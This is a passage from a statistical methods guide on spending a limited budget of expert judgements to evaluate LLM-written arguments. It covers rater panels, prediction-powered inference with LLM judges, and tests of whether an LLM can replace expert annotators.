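These win rates reflect the expert's choices, and noise in those choices pulls them towards 50 per cent. If one system actually writes the better critique 70 per cent of the time, but the expert recognises the better one only 67 per cent of the time, its expected win rate is 56.8 per cent. Detecting a difference from 50 per cent then takes about 420 pairs instead of 47.

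With scores, the researcher compares the two systems' averages. Let T be the variance in quality between one system's arguments and E the noise in a single score. If experts give that system's arguments B scores in total, with k scores per argument, the variance of its average is

(kT + E)/B

For a fixed number of scores per system, the margin is always smallest when each argument is scored once (k = 1). A second score on the same argument reduces only the scoring noise, while a score on a new argument also reduces the variation due to which arguments were sampled. With the figures from the scale example, scoring 60 arguments per system once gives a margin of 0.09 on the difference between the systems, while scoring 30 per system twice gives 0.11.

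*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. It measured how often repeated studies would rank systems in the same order. Rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each.

Other work finds that adding raters sometimes helps more than adding items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated tests of which of two models better matches human ratings. When the test counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped most. When it compared the models' average errors, adding ratings per item helped most, and even with 1,000 items the test needed at least 25 raters per item. No expert panel could supply 25,000 ratings, so a researcher with 120 judgements has to look for large differences.

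"More raters" can also mean a larger panel without more ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that studies need more raters once the analysis accounts for each person's habits across items. For one set of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

In a small panel, each rater's habits also affect the result. Suppose philosophers differ in how often they prefer system A's critiques, with a standard deviation of 8 points, because some like thought experiments more than others. For 120 pairs and a win rate near 50 per cent, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 9 points, but it ignores these differences. With them included, the margin for estimating what philosophers in general would prefer is 18 points if one person judges all the pairs, 13 if three share them and 10 if ten do. Hiring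 ten philosophers for two hours each is therefore a much better use of the budget than hiring one for 20 hours, provided that training them doesn't use up the time.

### Letting an LLM rate the rest

A researcher may have 2,000 arguments and only 120 expert scores. An LLM can score all 2,000 cheaply, but using its scores alone is risky even if it usually agrees with people. Suppose it overrates one of two equally good systems by 0.05 because that system writes more confidently. With 1,000 arguments per system and a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the difference is 0.011, so the false gap is more than four standard errors and looks highly significant.

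Arawjo (2026) simulated many such cases in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. For ratings on a short numerical scale, false findings were most common when the agreement statistic was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect".

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the expert scores to estimate the LLM's bias and remove it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate of the average human score as

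λ × (LLM's average on the unlabelled arguments) + average of (human score − λ × LLM score) on the labelled ones

Suppose λ is 1. The LLM's average is 0.62 on the 1,880 arguments that no expert has scored. On the other 120, its average is 0.60 and the experts' is 0.45, so its scores are 0.15 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.15, or 0.47. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the LLM is badly biased, as long as the 120 are a random sample. λ controls how much weight the LLM's scores get. At 0, the estimate is the experts' average, and software can calculate the value that makes the estimate most precise.

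The benefit depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the LLM's scores and the experts'. With n expert scores and N arguments in total, the combined data are worth

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

expert scores. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines this *effective sample size* as the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow confidence interval without the LLM. For 120 expert scores and 2,000 arguments, it is 148 if ρ² is 0.2, 192 if it is 0.4 and 351 if it is 0.7. Arawjo's simulations suggest that an LLM is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not when it is below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, with an absolute minimum of 15, and tuning the LLM's instructions only on other items.

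Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the question round and asks how many human ratings a study needs. If n* human ratings would be enough without an LLM, then with N LLM ratings the study needs

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

human ones, where R² is the same quantity as ρ². This is the effective-sample formula rearranged. If the target is 200, R² is 0.7 and the LLM rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough. More LLM ratings hardly help after that, because n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

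Kim also considers having people rate more of the items on which the LLM is less reliable. In one example, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The smallest sufficient sample has 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101 items, so the reduction is small. In Kim's most favourable case, it is about 13 per cent.

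Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot, and if they overestimate it, they will collect too few human ratings. Kim's method also covers only one rater per item and treats that rating as the gold standard, which is a serious limitation for arguments. If a single expert score has a reliability of 0.44, even an LLM that scored every argument at its true quality would have an R² of only 0.44, so Arawjo's threshold of 0.4 is close to the highest R² any LLM could reach without sharing the expert's biases. Adding that LLM's scores would make 120 expert scores about as informative as 205 expert scores alone.

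Pairwise verdicts are even less promising. When each side wins about half the time, the correlation between two sets of verdicts is twice their agreement minus 1. A judge that agrees with experts on 70 per cent of pairs therefore has a ρ² of only 0.16, and would need 82 per cent agreement to reach 0.4. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68 per cent of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. By this formula, using its verdicts would increase the effective number of human verdicts by at most 16 per cent. The study therefore trained a filter to find comparisons on which the LLM was likely to agree with people. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings of several systems, including when earlier verdicts influence the choice of pairs.

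Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reduction in their own tests was smaller than that.

### Testing whether an LLM can replace an expert

Some researchers want to stop using experts after an initial check. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this, which needs at least three people to rate the same items:

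1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, check whether the LLM or that person is closer to the others' ratings. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the LLM's success rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the LLM's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the human raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With 0.2, the LLM can pass even if its success rate is 15 points below the expert's, so passing doesn't show that it is as good as an expert. They found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough with an ε of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with 0.1. Their standard test needs at least 30 items.

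The 120 judgements cover 40 arguments, each judged by three experts. Suppose the LLM ties with each expert on 55 per cent of the arguments and does better on half of the rest. The difference between their success rates then has a standard error of 0.106. The allowance of 0.2 is 1.9 standard errors, and the corrected test requires about 2, so an LLM exactly as good as the experts would have roughly an even chance of passing the test against any given expert. With 80 arguments, the chance would be about three in four, but the experts would need 40 hours.

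If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less skilled raters and testing whether the LLM's ratings are closer to the expert's than theirs are. This would suit a dataset like the one from Cooper and colleagues, in which one person did most of the rating.

The original test requires the same people to rate many items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, so each item can have a different set of at least three raters. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the LLM's, and recalculates agreement. The LLM passes if the results clearly show that disagreement rises by less than 10 per cent. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.40 among people, disagreement is 0.60 and must stay below 0.66, so alpha must stay above 0.34.

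In simulations, when an LLM was more accurate than the human raters, the test accepted it 88 per cent of the time with 100 items and 98 per cent with 200. It accepted less accurate LLMs less than 5 per cent of the time. But rating 100 arguments three times each takes 50 hours at ten minutes a rating.

Omar and colleagues found that, across 20 data sets and 18 LLMs, the LLMs passed in only 47 per cent of cases, even with the best of several prompting methods. None passed on a data set about persuasion, where alpha was 0.31 among people and fell to between 0.01 and 0.18 when an LLM replaced one of them.

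They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even an LLM that answers at random can pass. The lawyers' pairwise verdicts, with a kappa of about 0.1, would not qualify. A panel that disagrees this much should improve its instructions or choose clearer pairs before using the test.

### What 20 hours buys for each aim

The table assumes ten minutes per judgement, unrelated items, and the noise levels in the examples above. "Detects" means four times out of five.

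| Aim | Format | Items | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure an LLM judge's agreement with experts | One verdict per pair | 120 pairs | 70% agreement, give or take 8 points |
| The same, with a check on the experts | One verdict per pair, two on some | 90 pairs, 30 judged twice | 70% agreement, give or take 9.5 points |
| Choose between two LLM judges | One verdict per pair | 120 pairs | Detects a gap in agreement of 14 points |
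| Place arguments on a scale by scoring | Two or three rubric scores each | 60 or 40 arguments | Reliability of 0.61 or 0.70 |
| Place arguments on a scale by comparing | 12 comparisons each | 20 arguments | Reliability of about 0.76, or 0.55 if they are close in quality |
| Tell two systems apart by comparing | One verdict per pair | 120 pairs | Detects a win rate of 63% |
| Tell two systems apart by scoring | One rubric score each | 60 arguments per system | Difference in averages, give or take 0.09 on a 0–1 scale |
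| Estimate average quality with an LLM's help | One rubric score each, chosen at random | 120 of 2,000 arguments | As precise as 192 expert scores if ρ² is 0.4 |
| Show that an LLM can replace an expert | Three experts per argument | 40 arguments | Too few for a dependable test |
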